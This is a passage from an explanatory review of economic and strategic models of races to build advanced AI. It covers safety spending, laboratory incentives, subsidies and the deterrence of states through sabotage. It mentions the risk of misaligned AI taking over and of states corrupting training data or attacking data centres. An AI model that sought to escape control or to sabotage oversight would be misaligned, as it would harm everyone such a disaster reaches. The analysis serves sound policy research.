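The race in *Racing to Ruin* is less forgiving, because a firm that stops can never start again. Danger comes only from pushing the technology forward, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning from what they have built. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop no later than the point where the proportional gain in profit from going slightly further equals the hazard. At that point a firm left racing alone would choose to stop, so each firm knows that if it stops, its rival will too.

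Competition still leads rivals to develop their technology further than they otherwise would. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms divide a prize that grows with their technology. They stop when the hazard reaches 0.3 per unit of time if they always split the prize equally, but may continue until it reaches 0.8 if the more advanced firm gets a larger share.

When a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain. If the delay is short, both firms always stop eventually, but each would rather stop second.

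Because of this temptation, more transparency can sometimes make matters worse. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that will never stop. With little trust, both firms race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race forever, depending on what each expects. Faster detection can then do harm at first, because a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes safe enough to be an equilibrium again only when detection is faster still.

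### Why information can help here and hurt in a one-shot race

In Armstrong and colleagues' one-shot race, information made disaster more likely. This conflicts with Fudenberg and Koh's result less than it seems to, because the two models involve different kinds of information. Armstrong's teams learn about capabilities before making their only decision, so nobody can respond if one of them gambles. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what their rivals are doing while there is still time to respond, so they can reward restraint and punish cheating.

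Fudenberg and Koh's models also assume that the race has no finish line and profits continue indefinitely, so a firm that cheats always has something left to lose. I think this assumption is the biggest obstacle to applying their results to superintelligence. If a secret lead of a few months gave a project a decisive strategic advantage, its rivals would respond too late to matter, and the threat of their response would not deter anyone from cheating.

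Inspections might let rivals respond to cheating but also show them that they are level or falling behind, because an evaluator who confirms that a project is pacing also learns how close it is to superintelligence. Publishing only whether the project is pacing would avoid the second effect. This would be hard in practice, since the evidence for a project's speed is how its capabilities change over time.

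### A disaster that both sides would suffer

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of a disaster that would ruin every project may not make any of them hold back, however terrible the disaster would be.

Two states can each deploy AGI, at a cost *I*. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth *V*, of which the state that did not deploy gets a share *S*. Otherwise disaster costs each state *D*. The payoffs are

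deploying first: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

letting the rival deploy: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A state wants to deploy first if the upper line is larger. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines and cancels out. The condition is therefore *V* > *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π], which does not depend on *D*.

For example, let π = 0.8, *V* = 100, *I* = 10, *D* = 1,000 and *S* = 0. Deploying first gives 80 − 200 − 10, or −130. Letting the rival deploy gives −200. The state therefore deploys first even though its expected payoff is negative. If *D* is ten times as large, the payoffs are −1,930 and −2,000, and deploying first is still better by 70.

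Tan calls the range of *V* where this happens the "suicide region". With *D* at 1,000, it runs from 12.5 to 262.5. With *D* at 10,000, its upper end rises to about 2,500. A worse disaster doesn't change the incentive to deploy first, but it makes deployment a losing bet at more values of *V*.

The cancellation depends on what a state expects to happen if it waits. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster. Tan points out that a nuclear standoff is different because a state that doesn't strike first can expect peace to continue, so the damage from war counts fully against striking.

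Now suppose that restraint by one state makes its rival less hurried. The rival tests for longer, and its chance of success rises from 0.8 to 0.9. Waiting then gives −100, which is better than the −130 from deploying first. With *S* = 0 and the rival's improved chance written as π′, deploying first is better only if

π*V* − *I* > (π′ − π)*D*.

If the size of the disaster, *D*, is large enough, it will always deter deployment, and this also holds if the rival might not deploy at all. With *D* at 1,000, waiting is better if there is more than a 35% chance that the rival will hold back too. With *D* at 10,000, a 3.5% chance is enough, so even a small chance of mutual restraint can outweigh the advantage of going first.

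Tan accepts that restraint may be stable before a race begins, as in Abraham and colleagues' model. But Tan argues that once a race is under way, each side should take its rival's acceleration as given. That assumption may hold in the last days before deployment, if a rival has a finished system and has decided to use it. It is much less plausible years earlier, when each side is rushing partly because the other is.

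The effect can also be reversed. If a state thinks its rival is less careful and has only a 0.7 chance of success, it expects −300 from waiting, and a larger *D* makes it hurry more. Tan calls this the "saviour's trap" and cites heads of AI companies who justify racing by saying they will be safer than their competitors, which can't be true of all of them.

Tan proposes two remedies that change the payoffs. One is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification. The deposit would have to be worth twice *D* to align private incentives with the interests of both states, and Tan admits that nobody could post that much against a global catastrophe. The other is to share the prize. In the example with *D* at 1,000, the second state would need to receive about 49% of the prize. Both remedies need someone to enforce them.

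Monitoring can help without changing the payoffs, at least for a while. If the leader can verify that its rival is years from being able to deploy, it has time to wait. But Tan warns that a state may rush out an unsafe system of its own if it sees that its rival is about to succeed.

### Leaders, laggards and waiting to learn

A central question in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the 2022 working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, is what a state will do when it is behind. In its model, two states slowly learn about a dangerous technology, moving at random from basic to intermediate knowledge and then to mastery. In each period a state can wait or deploy. With intermediate knowledge, it can deploy either the most powerful version it can build or a weaker one that it understands better. The more powerful version gives it a better chance of winning but carries more risk of a disaster for both states.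 With mastery there is no risk. Waiting gives a state time to learn how to deploy more safely, but its rival may win in the meantime.

In one of the paper's examples, deploying the most advanced system a developer knows how to build has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, and deploying a system one step less advanced has a 1% chance. A laggard with basic knowledge can build only one version, so it must take the 11% risk or wait. If it catches up, it can deploy an equally powerful system with a 1% risk.

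This is why the safety of a wide lead depends on the laggard. Catching up raises the risk if the laggard would otherwise wait, because the laggard then has something worth deploying, but lowers the risk if the laggard is hostile and capable enough to gamble straight away. The most dangerous laggard is close enough to have a chance but too far behind to win safely. The leader may respond by taking more risk, partly to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

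The paper also finds that making a technology safer can make disaster more likely. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and deploying the most powerful version the states know how to build carries a 21% risk of disaster. Both states wait while one is behind, and if they draw level, they deploy only the weaker version. Under the paper's rules, the total chance of disaster works out at about 4%. If safety research cuts the 21% risk to 16%, both states deploy their most powerful version at once, and the total chance of disaster rises to about 17%. Further safety improvements reduce the danger from there, but the 16% risk would have to fall to about 4% to make up for the change in behaviour.

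This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where faster safety progress favours restraint. In their model, progress shortens the wait until a capability is safe, so developers give up less by waiting. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, it instead makes deploying today less dangerous, so developers have less reason to wait. A test that shows when a system is ready might therefore encourage restraint more than a partial fix for a system that is not.

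Lower enmity has a more consistent effect. In the basic model it never raises the risk, at least when the states settle on the safest equilibrium available, which is the one the paper studies. Stafford and colleagues are therefore wary of advising other countries to help the laggard or the leader, and think building trust between the rivals may work better.

A leader can also give the laggard a reason to wait. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a bargain in which the laggard stays out of one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer, because each side would lose something by breaking it.

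## What makes laboratories hurry, and how much safety spending helps

The race models above explain why projects might hurry without separating a project's wish to win from its disregard for the danger it imposes on others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a working paper by the economist Li Gan, separates these two reasons and gives illustrative numbers for each. It also estimates how much safety investment helps if the race continues.

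### Capability, safety knowledge and two kinds of hazard

Gan follows competing laboratories through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research (which trains stronger models) and safety research. At full speed, the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%, respectively.

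Capability grows faster over the period because better models help with the research and each laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, and half of the progress comes in the last three. A laboratory that halves its research share finishes after 22 months, rather than taking twice as long (36 months), because it has more chips by the time it reaches each stage.

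Safety knowledge builds up month by month and makes every later model less dangerous. A year of safety research at the 5% share cuts the later hazard to 36% of what it would otherwise be.

Just having a capable model is dangerous, and this "state hazard" builds up for as long as the laboratory keeps the model. Training a more capable one adds "step hazard", which builds up with each gain in capability, because nobody can be sure beforehand how the new model will behave. The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the sum of both over the whole period, and the probability of disaster is 1 − e^(−*H*), where e ≈ 2.718. An *H* of 1.39 means a 75% risk.

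Delay therefore gives laboratories more time to learn about safety before they reach each level of capability, but it also exposes them to each level for longer. If safety research taught them nothing, slowing down would only add danger. Gan sets the rate of learning so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Both figures are judgements from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for American regulation. The 40% there applies to a system of government risk limits, not to a pause. If researchers can learn most safety lessons only from stronger models, a pause would help less than Gan assumes.

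### When a laboratory accepts one more month of delay

Suppose several laboratories are level, and one considers finishing a month later. If nobody causes a disaster, it will own a stake that it keeps whoever leads the market, and it may also win a prize that goes to the market leader. Its decision depends on five quantities:

- *V* is the value of a month, meaning the fall in cumulative hazard if every laboratory takes one month longer.
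- *N* is the number of laboratories.
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, or the cost of waiting a month for the payoff.
- κ (kappa) measures how strongly the contest rewards an early finish. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by e^κ.
- π is the prize as a share of everything the laboratories stand to own. (In Tan's model, π was the chance that AGI is safe.)

If only one laboratory takes the extra month, the cumulative hazard falls by *V*/*N*, because that laboratory produces only one *N*th of the danger. Waiting costs it *r*. Its chance of winning also falls by κ(*N* − 1)/*N*², which costs it a fraction κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* of its expected payoff. The month is worth taking if *V*/*N* is at least as large as the two costs together. Multiplying by *N* gives

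racing laboratory: *V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Under a common rule, all the laboratories take the extra month together. The hazard falls by the full *V*, nobody's odds of winning change, and the only cost is the wait:

common rule: *V* ≥ *r*.

In the baseline there are three laboratories, *r* is 0.25% a month, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5. With these values, a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. The hurdle (the smallest *V* that justifies another month) is 0.25% under a common rule and about 8.3% for a racing laboratory. Waiting accounts for 0.25 points of the 8.3%, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. A racing laboratory would therefore refuse a month worth 5%, although all three would gain by taking it together.

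### Racing compared with a common rule

In the baseline, *V* is higher when laboratories go faster. They slow down only until *V* has fallen to their hurdle. The four rows below show the results with both reasons for speed, each one alone, and neither. Gan's formula for the finishing date gives the 37 months in the second row.

| Situation | Hurdle per month | Research share | Takeoff period | Risk of disaster |
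|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only: each laboratory counts all its own danger | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only: the prize ignores speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The extra risk comes from the contest and from laboratories' failure to count all the danger they create, and the share due to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction that a common rule achieves. If laboratories already count all the danger they create, removing the contest cuts the risk from 33% to 6%, or 39% of the same reduction. The average is 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger needs a month to be three times as valuable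 before it will give up any private advantage, including a better chance at the prize.

The common rule in the table is extreme because it leaves almost no computing power for capability research. The work still finishes in 69 months, but only because each laboratory's computing power grows about 2,900-fold in that time. Investors might not pay for so many chips if laboratories could barely use them for capability research. A rule that could delay the finish by at most 12 months would cut the risk to 47%.

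The rule also maximizes the laboratories' combined payoffs. These payoffs leave out the harm a disaster would do to everyone else and the benefits customers would get from earlier AI. A government that counted that harm and those benefits might choose a different speed.

### How much depends on the 75%

The racing row of the table is an assumption, because the 75% is a scenario input and Gan chose κ so that racing laboratories would put exactly half their computing power into research. The 7.5 points attributed to the contest are therefore the remainder after waiting and the hazard externality account for 0.75.

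I think the weakest part of this inference is the assumption that laboratories believe the 75% figure. At a given speed, *V* is proportional to the cumulative hazard, so a laboratory that expects less danger sees less value in delay. If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, the value of a month falls under 0.75%, and laboratories would put more than half their computing power into research even if speed didn't improve their chance of winning. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%. Those surveys didn't cover a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than the average future, but laboratories that shared the researchers' view could race just because they thought the danger was small.

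Gan repeats the calculation with a full-speed risk of 25%, taken from a 2022 forecast of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. The racing hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, and a common rule cuts the risk to 3.8%. Removing the contest before the hazard externality now closes 69% of the gap between racing and a common rule, and removing it afterwards closes 20%. On average, the contest accounts for 44% of the gap, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause. The case for a common rule holds at both levels of risk, but the contest is the main problem only at the higher one.

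The calibration also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes a 50% research share an equilibrium. The same total danger is spread over fewer months, so each month at a given level is more dangerous and speeding up avoids more exposure. If κ stays at 0.075 and takeoff lasts 12 months, laboratories race at the highest speed the model allows, with 95% of their computing power in research and a 79% risk of disaster.

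Two other changes make delay less useful and have the same effect on the calibration. In the first, the risk stays above about 49% after a 12-month pause, which means that researchers learn too little from safety work. In the second, more than about 79% of the hazard is state hazard, which comes from having models.

### More laboratories

With the prize and each laboratory's own stake unchanged, adding laboratories raises the hurdle:

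| Laboratories | Hurdle per month | Research share | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |

With more laboratories, each one takes into account a smaller share of the danger and has more rivals to win the prize from. The table assumes that, at a given speed, the industry as a whole is equally dangerous however many laboratories it has. If each laboratory instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, laboratories may slow down as their number grows. Even then, total risk rises as the number of laboratories grows from one to five in every case Gan calculates.

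*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, also links more firms to more risk. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even at an expected loss. Dziuda explains in a summary from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that a firm that leaves the race would still suffer from a rival's disaster, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

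Whether extra money or computing power makes AGI safer depends on the same critical number of firms. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. With few firms, they can also make it safer, because each firm has room to spend on safety as well as speed, but in a crowded race they increase the risk. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. The researchers also think a cautious public project could help by developing AI more safely and encouraging private firms to slow down.

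*Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes all of them less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium. The models therefore all imply that a race is more dangerous than a single developer, but they differ on whether merging five laboratories into three would help.

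### Publishing findings immediately

If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, all would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. In Gan's model, this removes both causes of the race. A laboratory that slowed down would delay everyone's progress equally, so its odds of winning would not change. It would also reduce the danger from the whole shared frontier, not just its own part. The benefits and drawbacks of delay would then be in the same proportion as under a common rule, so laboratories would choose the same overall speed as under that rule.

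Here the findings themselves spread, so no team has a lead left to defend. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, teams learned how capable they or their rivals were but couldn't use each other's work.

Real publication would fall well short of this. A laboratory that delays publishing gets a head start, and any research kept private gives laboratories a reason to hurry again. The model also leaves out that foreign rivals would receive the findings. It counts only disasters from misaligned AI, and not the harm people might deliberately cause with published methods.

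### One laboratory's restraint

Suppose one of the three laboratories adopts the common rule's 0.06% research share alone. In the model, its rivals respond by cutting their research shares from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. If they didn't react, it would fall only to about 61%, because they would still produce two-thirds of the original hazard. The drop to 57% is 27% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. A laboratory that alone cuts its research share to 10% achieves 30% of the reduction from a 10% limit on all three.

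The rivals slow down because each now has almost a half chance of winning instead of a third, and a further lead adds less to what it already expects. In a nearly level race between *N* laboratories, rivals slow down if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the stake that each laboratory keeps anyway, and speed up if it is less. The baseline prize, three times the stake, is exactly on the boundary, so rivals do not respond to a small step towards restraint. By contrast, UChicago Harris reports that rivals in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model should slow down when one firm credibly commits to more safety.

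Each laboratory in Gan's model also chooses one research share for the entire takeoff period, so it can't slow down for a month, watch its rivals and speed up again if they cheat. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can do this, which is why they can sustain restraint. Gan's finding that voluntary restraint fails therefore results partly from the assumption that each laboratory's share is fixed, and it applies best when laboratories can't see each other's progress.

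### Why faster racing offsets safety investment

In the race, a laboratory with more safety knowledge has less reason to wait. If its models are already safer, another month of safety research removes less danger. *V* then falls below the hurdle at the old speed, so the laboratory moves computing power into capability research until *V* equals the hurdle again.

Gan tests this by raising every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25%. Racing laboratories then increase their research share from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers, and the risk falls from 75% to 53.6%. If they had kept their research share at 50%, the risk would have fallen to about 46%, according to Gan's formulas. Faster racing therefore cancels about a quarter of the reduction in risk that the extra safety spending would otherwise have achieved.

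Most of the remaining risk comes instead from the slow growth of safety knowledge. Five times as much computing power for safety makes this knowledge grow only 1.6 times as fast, because half of the original learning needed no dedicated computing power and the other half has diminishing returns. Even laboratories that did not speed up would have little time to learn. A common rule with the same 25% safety share would cut the risk to 4.1%.

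More productive safety research has a similar effect. If laboratories learned 25% more from each month of it, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at the old speed. But racing laboratories would speed up, putting 61% of their computing power into research, and the risk would fall only to 66%. For the larger improvements that Gan tries, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

So in this model safety investment always helps, unlike in Stafford and colleagues' example, where a partial improvement made disaster more likely. But it can't replace a limit on speed, so Gan doesn't expect the race to be slowed by the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September 2026 agreement on safety controls and audits.

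### Cheaper chips and subsidies

Governments can also influence safety through the price of computing power. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Performance, *p*, is proportional to *X*ₚ^β, where *X*ₚ is the computing power used for performance. Safety, the odds of avoiding a disaster, is proportional to *X*ₛ^α/*p*^θ, where *X*ₛ is the computing power used for safety. When θ is high, better performance makes a system much harder to keep safe.

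If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by *c*, its safety changes by a factor of *c*^(α − θβ). Increasing both in proportion therefore lowers safety when θ is greater than α/β. For identical developers, this is also the condition under which more expensive computing power makes disaster less likely.

If α and β are both ½, for example, quadrupling computing power doubles performance. If θ is 2, quadrupling both kinds of spending halves the odds of avoiding disaster. Odds of 9 to 1 would fall to 4.5 to 1, raising the risk that the developer causes a disaster from 10% to 18%. If θ is ½, the same increase in spending lowers the risk from 10% to about 7%. Cheaper chips therefore increase the risk only if performance makes safety hard enough to achieve, and nobody has measured θ for systems near superintelligence.

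A very large subsidy to one developer can bring the risk close to zero, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can win while spending heavily on safety. A smaller subsidy may increase the risk, because it pays for more performance without ending the race. The result for large subsidies assumes that the prize is the same however capable the winner's system is. A government that gave such a subsidy would also be creating an overwhelming leader, which could alarm other states in ways the model leaves out.

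Helping the more careful developer doesn't always make the race safer. Suppose two developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. If the more careful one gets cheaper chips, its rival may cut safety to keep up. For many of the parameter values Jensen and colleagues tried, subsidising the less careful developer is better, because a lead reduces the pressure on it to cut safety, and its more careful rival won't cut safety as far to catch up.

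The answer can change if the developers differ instead in how difficult they think safety is. Subsidising the more worried developer is better when the difference is large enough and only the winner can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many combinations of values, but did not prove that they hold for all values.

### How much society should spend

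Laboratories decide for themselves how much to spend on safety, and their choice may be far from what everyone else would want. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will develop advanced AI and calculates how much a society should spend to make it safer. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety policy. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000.

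What society should actually spend depends on how much risk the money removes. In Jones's baseline there is a 1% risk of extinction after ten years, and unlimited spending could eliminate half of it. Spending one full year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Let *W* be the value of eliminating all the removable risk, in years of GDP, *T* the number of years available, and ξ (xi) the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate. Spending something is then better than spending nothing roughly when

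ξ × *T* × *W* > 1.

In the baseline, *W* is 0.6, so the left-hand side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. In the full model, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. If spending were a fifth as effective, the left-hand side would be 0.6, and society should spend nothing.

Because nobody knows the right values for the model's inputs, Jones runs ten million simulations that draw them from wide ranges, including extinction risks from 0% to 2%. The best spending level averages 8.1% of GDP a year. It is at least 1% in 65% of the simulations, but zero in 33%, mostly where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. These figures give no weight to future generations. A modest weight raises the average to 18.4%. Jones told Gilson (2026), who writes for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the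 right number was.

The conclusion that governments should spend much more doesn't depend on Jones's model. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, reach it for catastrophic risks in general, using standard cost-benefit analysis with no special concern for the distant future. The exact amount depends much more on the model, above all on ξ, for which Jones has only assumed values.

Jones's model also has no race, so laboratories in it don't speed up when safety improves. If going faster cancelled 30% of every reduction in risk, which is within the range that Gan finds, the baseline spending level in Jones's equation would fall from 15.8% of GDP to about 12%. This offset reduces the value of safety spending but comes nowhere near eliminating it.

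Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research. Under Jensen and colleagues' condition, the tax itself would make identical developers safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Otherwise the developers' own safety would fall, and the research funded by the tax would have to offset that loss before it could improve safety overall.

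## How a race could lead to sabotage or war between states

States in a race to superintelligence can cut corners on safety, as companies can, but they can also use force. A preventive attack can make sense to a state that expects to lose the race, even if both sides would prefer a settlement.

### Why a state might attack before it falls behind

Suppose countries A and B each hold half of what is at stake between them, with the total set at 1. A is close to superintelligence, and B expects to have only 0.1 once A gets there. If B attacks A's project now, it has a 70% chance of stopping the project and keeping its 0.5, and a 30% chance of failing and being left with 0.1. That averages 0.38, but A's retaliation would reduce it by 0.08, so B expects 0.3 from attacking. B attacks because this is more than the 0.1 it expects from peace.

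The fight hurts A too. If the damage is worth 0.22, A expects 0.4, and the two countries together lose 0.3. Both would do better if A promised B a share between 0.3 and 0.6 and kept the promise. But once A had superintelligence, it could take 0.9, and B couldn't make it settle for less. B can foresee this, so B attacks despite the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a bargain to war but one of them will later have no reason to keep the bargain.

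A could pay B in advance, but that works only if there is enough time. Let *f* be the part of the total value that falls before superintelligence arrives. Even if A gave B all of that value, B would expect *f* + 0.1(1 − *f*), which reaches 0.3 only when *f* is at least 22%. If the balance of power is about to shift quickly, no advance payment is large enough. B could also take the payment and attack anyway.

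Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, finds it hard to imagine how the United States could make a promise that would still bind it after it gained a decisive strategic advantage, because ordinary international pressure would no longer work. He raises the possibility of building the promise into the AI itself. The United States could train its systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any new system without the same safeguard, though it might not want to restrict itself that much. Even without a promise, B's prospects might be better than 0.1. With a decisive advantage, A would win a confrontation, but it could still lose trade, resources or a few cities.

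In this example, B gains by attacking when 0.4*q* is greater than *k*, where *q* is the chance that the attack stops A's project and *k* is B's loss from retaliation. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), describes three ways to prevent an attack. A can protect its project, which lowers *q*, or threaten to retaliate, which raises *k*. It can also offer B something, such as access to the technology, so that B expects more than 0.1 from peace. If *q* is 70%, the threat of retaliation is enough only if *k* is greater than 0.28.

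### Misjudged strength and fear for nuclear deterrents

B might attack even if it thought A would probably not dominate it. Suppose B thinks A will dominate it with probability *p*, and expects to keep its 0.5 otherwise. B then expects to gain from attacking if 0.4*pq* is greater than *k*. With the original values of *q* and *k*, this is true when *p* is above 29%.

B could easily misjudge *p*. AI capabilities are harder to measure than numbers of planes and missiles, and Rendall and colleagues note that tests of AI systems are imprecise and often misleading. Two states could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win a war. One of them might also have secretly broken into the other's military networks, so that the victim enters a crisis with false confidence. Rendall and colleagues add that a race could push states to automate their nuclear launch decisions, leaving people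 less time to correct a mistake.

Secrecy makes the guessing harder. A has good reason to hide its progress from thieves and saboteurs, but the less B knows, the more it has to rely on its fears. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about what to do. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage thinks speed is the problem because it makes developers cut corners. The editors ask whether competitive pressure would make openness less likely. If so, Kreps's proposal would speed up the race without the openness meant to make it safer.

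The danger would be greatest if a state believed that a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence could do this. It might find hidden submarines and launchers, secretly disable warheads with mouse-sized drones, and use robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

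James Fearon, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that reaching AGI first would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed state, so neither an intense arms race nor a preventive attack is worth its dangers. To disarm such a state, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of its nuclear forces at the first attempt, without being able to rehearse the real operation. The defender has many inexpensive countermeasures, such as disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, using decoys and choosing its moves by coin toss, which no intelligence can predict. If missile defence became perfect, the defender could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities, much as smugglers bring in drugs. Fearon worries more about AI that helps terrorists make biological and chemical weapons.

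Fearon's argument has an advantage over Aschenbrenner's because the defender needs only a few warheads to survive, while the attacker needs almost complete success. Delaney thinks dozens of warheads might survive even an attack by miniature drones. But Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could manipulate a country's leaders, and he offers no considered view on AI systems that pursue their own goals. Even a sound deterrent may not prevent war, because, as Mueller stresses, leaders act on what they believe about AI. A state that has lost faith in its deterrent might attack to prevent a disarming strike that was never possible.

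### The threat of sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the possibility of a preventive attack can help keep the peace. A state that races to superintelligence endangers every other state if it loses control of it, and can dominate them if it keeps control. Its rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project either way, and a state that expects sabotage has little reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war, and they think it already describes relations between the AI powers.

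A state would begin with espionage. It might then turn to covert sabotage, using insiders to corrupt training data or hackers to make a training run go slightly wrong. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply with cyberweapons. It could then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect cyberattacks to be enough in most cases.

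*Superintelligence Strategy* argues for a standoff in which states deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening sabotage, over the two main alternatives. It argues that a voluntary moratorium would probably fail because armed forces want the capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it, and because each side would suspect the other of secret work. It also argues against an American crash programme to build superintelligence first, because satellites would see the data centres and China would act before the programme was finished.

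Under MAIM, a state threatens to attack a rival's project before it has harmed anyone. The leader may find this harder to believe than a nuclear threat, which is to retaliate for an attack that has already happened. In the example, A's payoff is 0.5 if it holds back, 0.9 if it builds superintelligence undisturbed and 0.4 if B attacks, so A holds back only if it thinks an attack is more than 80% likely. A is easier to deter if it fears losing control of its own system. If it puts that risk at 15% and values the outcome at zero, it holds back once it thinks an attack is more than about 65% likely.

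### Would the threat work?

B first has to notice that A is close. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is easy, since a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would let a spy read most companies' internal messages. Large data centres are also visible from space. But Brundage doubts that outside signals alone can show what the chips inside are doing, and spies who know what a project has built may still misjudge what it will lead to. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's methods will produce superintelligence. B also needs time to react, which it won't have if AI improves too suddenly. If progress is too slow, A may never gain an advantage big enough for B to attack over. Delaney expects the change to take months to years, which would probably give B time to respond.

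Sabotage can also be hard to identify, because training runs often fail on their own. Hendrycks and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a saboteur can do serious damage with little diplomatic fallout. But a victim that blames an ordinary fault learns nothing about its rival's resolve. A state could also mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage and retaliate against a rival that did nothing. Mueller argues that hidden attacks weaken the threat of punishment because the victim may not know whom to punish. Covert sabotage may therefore delay a project but do little to deter the next one.

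Data centres themselves are easier to reach. No defence can currently protect one above ground from hypersonic missiles. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, building one underground would take three to five times as long and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs could also strike during construction. But the leader might spread its training over many sites, and destroying chips does not destroy what researchers have learned. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. A strategy of attacking a few huge targets would then stop working.

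Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to preserve this vulnerability by not fortifying their data centres. They cite the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. They also recommend security good enough to stop terrorists, but consider it impractical to stop a superpower. That leaves the weights of the leading models exposed to the main rival. Katzke and Futerman describe the resulting dilemma for the leading state, which can either let rivals steal its work and keep up, or prevent the theft and give them more reason to attack.

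B has no obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and colleagues single out the point at which AI systems do AI research without people, but a project can hand over that work one task at a time. A leader could also add chips and automation in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Delaney replies that a vague line can still deter, as when Russian pilots avoid provoking NATO countries even though they don't know exactly what would get them shot down. Delaney adds that an attacker would probably start with small acts of sabotage, from which the leader would learn where the line is while there was still time to negotiate.

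Finally, A has to believe that B would risk a war. China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Delaney thinks the United States might dismiss another. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think war would be more likely if one side's AI systems were clearly improving themselves very quickly, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A war could also begin over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Any attack on data centres would then be part of an existing war.

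Delaney combines these doubts into an estimate. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it will then attack effectively enough to delay American AI by six months or more, and a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The numbers are personal judgements, and Delaney treats the steps as largely independent, although he notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. The theory is still demanding because it requires all three steps. If each had an 80% chance, the chance of all three would be only 51%.

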